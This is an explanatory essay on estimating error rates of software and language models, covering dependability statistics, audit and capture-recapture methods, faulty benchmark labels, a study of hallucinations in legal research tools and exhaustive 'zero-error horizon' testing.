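Redundancy does not remove the problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, three programs vote, and each fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two programs fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would still most likely show no joint failure. The engineers could easily believe the estimate that assumes independence, though it is more than 300 times too low. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove independence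 in unreliable systems but can't establish it in extremely reliable ones. Similarly, showing by testing that an error gets past two layers of checks only once in a million outputs requires measuring how often both miss it.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by calculating how long a system is likely to keep working. For an observer with no prior knowledge, who has watched a system run without failure for a time *t*₀, the chance that it runs without failure for a further time *t* is

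*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

An observer who knows only that a system has worked without failure so far can give no better than even odds that it will work for as long again. After 300 answers without an error, there are roughly even odds that the next 300 will all be right, and about a 3% chance that the next 10,000 will be. A vendor's record with earlier products adds little. On similar assumptions, if all ten of its earlier products met their target, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next one won't.

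Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because many copies can answer questions at once. Generating three million answers is feasible, but judging them at five minutes each would take one person about 150 working years. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) similarly note that faster computers allow much longer tests, so doubts about whatever judges the results become more important.

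Other evidence can support a stronger claim than testing alone. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence about it. They treat a proof as evidence for a program's *probability of perfection*, the probability that it contains no faults.

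Suppose an engineer has good reason to be 99% sure that the invoice sum check program is perfect. The chance that it never fails is then at least 99%, however many invoices it processes. By contrast, confidence from testing alone shrinks as the number of future invoices grows. The system's structure can therefore reduce the testing needed, because engineers can prove the sum check correct and concentrate their tests on the steps they cannot prove, such as reading the page.

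The 99% is difficult to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complain that nobody collects data on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. In an earlier paper, they also warn of a specification gap, where the formal description does not match the real product or its surroundings.

### Estimating what gets through

A system's escape rate cannot be measured from its flags alone. In the earlier invoice example, the checker flagged 125 of 1,000 totals, and 80 of those were wrong. A clerk who reviews every flag learns about the 80 errors but not about the 20 among the 875 totals that passed. The clerk's records would be the same if those 875 totals contained no errors or 200 errors. Fewer flags could mean that the generator has improved or that the checker has become worse.

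The most direct remedy is to audit outputs that passed. The company draws a random sample of them, and a person checks each one against the original document. The sample has to be large enough. If 20 of the 875 totals are wrong, a sample of 100 still has about a 9% chance of containing none of them.

The auditor's mistakes must also be independent of the checker's. An auditor who reads the same faulty scan as the checker will approve the same wrong total. Auditors may also defer to the system's verdicts (automation bias), so the company should hide those verdicts and mix flagged outputs into the sample. If the auditor misses one error in five, finding no errors in a sample of 300 puts the upper bound on the error rate at 1.25% instead of 1%.

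Planting errors takes less work, because the company already knows where they are. If the checker catches 80% of the planted errors and also finds 80 real ones, there are probably about 100 real errors (80/0.8), and it missed about 20. This assumes that planted errors are as easy to catch as real ones. If the checker catches only half of the real errors, there are 160, and it missed 80. In the results for agent runs on HaluCheck, accuracy on planted errors had almost no relation to accuracy on natural ones, so this assumption can fail badly.

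A third method compares the errors that two checkers catch, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching, marking and releasing some and then counting the marked ones in a second catch. If the first checker finds *a* real errors, the second finds *b*, and *m* of these are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = *a* × *b* / *m*

Suppose there are 100 errors and each checker finds 80 of them. If their misses are independent, they find about 64 of the same errors, and the formula gives the right total of 100. Together they find 96, so they miss 4. If their misses are correlated, they might find 75 of the same errors. Together they then find only 85, and the formula gives a total of about 85.3. The company would conclude that the checkers missed almost nothing, although they missed 15 errors.

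### Faulty labels

All these tests need a person or program to decide which answers are wrong, and those decisions contain errors too. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and its answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A system that answered every question correctly would score 98%, and one that scored 100% would have given 20 wrong answers, perhaps because the benchmark and its key were in its training data.

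Faulty labels distort the measured error rate more as systems improve. If a system gets 0.1% of its answers wrong and the labellers mistakenly mark 1% of the right ones as wrong, the measured error rate is about 1.1%, and about ten in eleven of the supposed errors are correct answers. Testers can remove most of these false alarms by rechecking every answer marked as wrong. That alone doesn't find wrong answers that the labellers accepted, and the corrected rate may be too low, so testers also need to recheck a random sample of the answers marked as right.

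### An audit of legal research tools

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) reports such an audit of products that lawyers use. The products relied on *retrieval-augmented generation*, which searches a database for relevant documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, had claimed that retrieval-augmented generation reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

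The researchers preregistered 202 questions in March 2024 and put them to each tool by hand. Of these, 80 were general research questions, 70 depended on the place or date, 30 asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false assumption. People with legal expertise then sorted the answers:

- An answer was *accurate* if it was correct and cited valid sources for its main claims.
- It was *incomplete* if the tool declined to answer or gave a correct answer without sources.
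- It was *hallucinated* if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support the claim.

The last column of the table leaves out the incomplete answers and comes from the published rates.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, without incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
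| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

According to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026), GPT-4, answering without a database, hallucinated on 43% of the questions. Looking up documents helped, but far less than advertised. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate largely because it gave so few complete answers.

The result of a test depends on how it defines a hallucination. When someone asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, it cited a real case by another judge. The link worked, so the citation met the vendor's narrow definition of "hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would also meet that definition.

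Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. The researchers suspect that the system suppressed citations to overruled cases but kept the text based on them. This apparent safeguard may have made errors harder to find, because it left readers without a source to check.

In the study, a fourth labeller, who had no access to the first labels, judged 48 of the answers again and agreed with 85.4% of the original verdicts. That is enough agreement to distinguish a rate of 17% from one of 33%, but not to confirm a rate near zero. The sample was also too small to confirm such a rate, since a tool that made no errors on 202 questions could still have an error rate of 1.5%. The questions were not a random sample of lawyers' requests, and some were trick questions that contained a false assumption. These do not explain the results, because the tools were most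 accurate on them and also hallucinated often on general research questions.

Vendors can also decide what outsiders may test. Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's tool, so the first version of the study covered only Ask Practical Law AI. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) called this comparison unfair because the two products differ significantly. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw tool had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

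The rates describe products from 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions that the study did not cover their 2025 successors, LexisNexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel. In April 2026, a US appeals court found misleading arguments and false quotations from real cases in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel, though one brief does not establish an error rate. Thomson Reuters said its internal tests had found a lower rate than the study did, but LLRX quotes a legal blog's complaint that the vendors have not made such data public.

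### Testing every case

For some tasks, testers can use every problem up to a given size instead of a sample. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, proposes testing a model on every problem of size 1, then every problem of size 2, and so on until it makes a mistake. The *Zero-Error Horizon* is the largest size up to which every answer is right. The prompt stays fixed, and the model always chooses its most probable next token, so it should give the same answer each time. The table gives the results for GPT-5.2 without tools.

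| Task | Horizon | An error at the next size |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply two whole numbers | both up to 126 | 127 × 82 = 10,314 (correct: 10,414) |
| Is the number of 1s in a string of 0s and 1s even or odd? | 4 digits | "odd" for 11000 |
| Do the brackets in a string match? | 10 characters | "yes" for a string of 11, which is impossible |
| How many colours does a network need if linked points must differ? | 4 points | 3 colours where 2 are enough |

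GPT-5.2 got all 15,876 multiplications up to 126 × 126 right, so its error rate in that range was exactly zero under the conditions of the test. No statistical limit is needed, because every case was tested. A random sample might have missed the error that ended the run, 127 × 82. If that were the only mistake among the 16,129 multiplications up to 127 × 127, a sample of 300 would miss it about 98% of the time.

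Average accuracy can hide such gaps. Two versions of another model, Qwen2.5, both got 98.6% of the multiplications up to 99 × 99 right, but the horizon was 33 for the 32-billion-parameter version and 42 for the 72-billion-parameter version.

A result of zero errors applies only to the exact conditions of the test. With one prompt, a small Qwen2.5 model made no mistakes up to 15, but with another it failed at 13. Sato therefore recommends testing several prompts and using the lowest horizon for safety-critical work. Small rounding differences between the test computers and those running the final product can also affect the result. The results are for GPT-5.2 in January 2026, so testers would have to measure newer models such as GPT-6 Astra separately.

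The method requires tasks with a natural size and a known answer for every case, which excludes most questions people ask about law or medicine. The number of cases also grows quickly with size. There are 30 strings of 0s and 1s with up to four digits, but more than two billion with up to 30 digits. Sato expects larger ranges will eventually need mathematical proof instead of exhaustive testing.

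A model with a calculator might have no upper limit on the size of the numbers it can multiply. But it has to decide when to use the calculator, and it may work out a small product itself and get it wrong.
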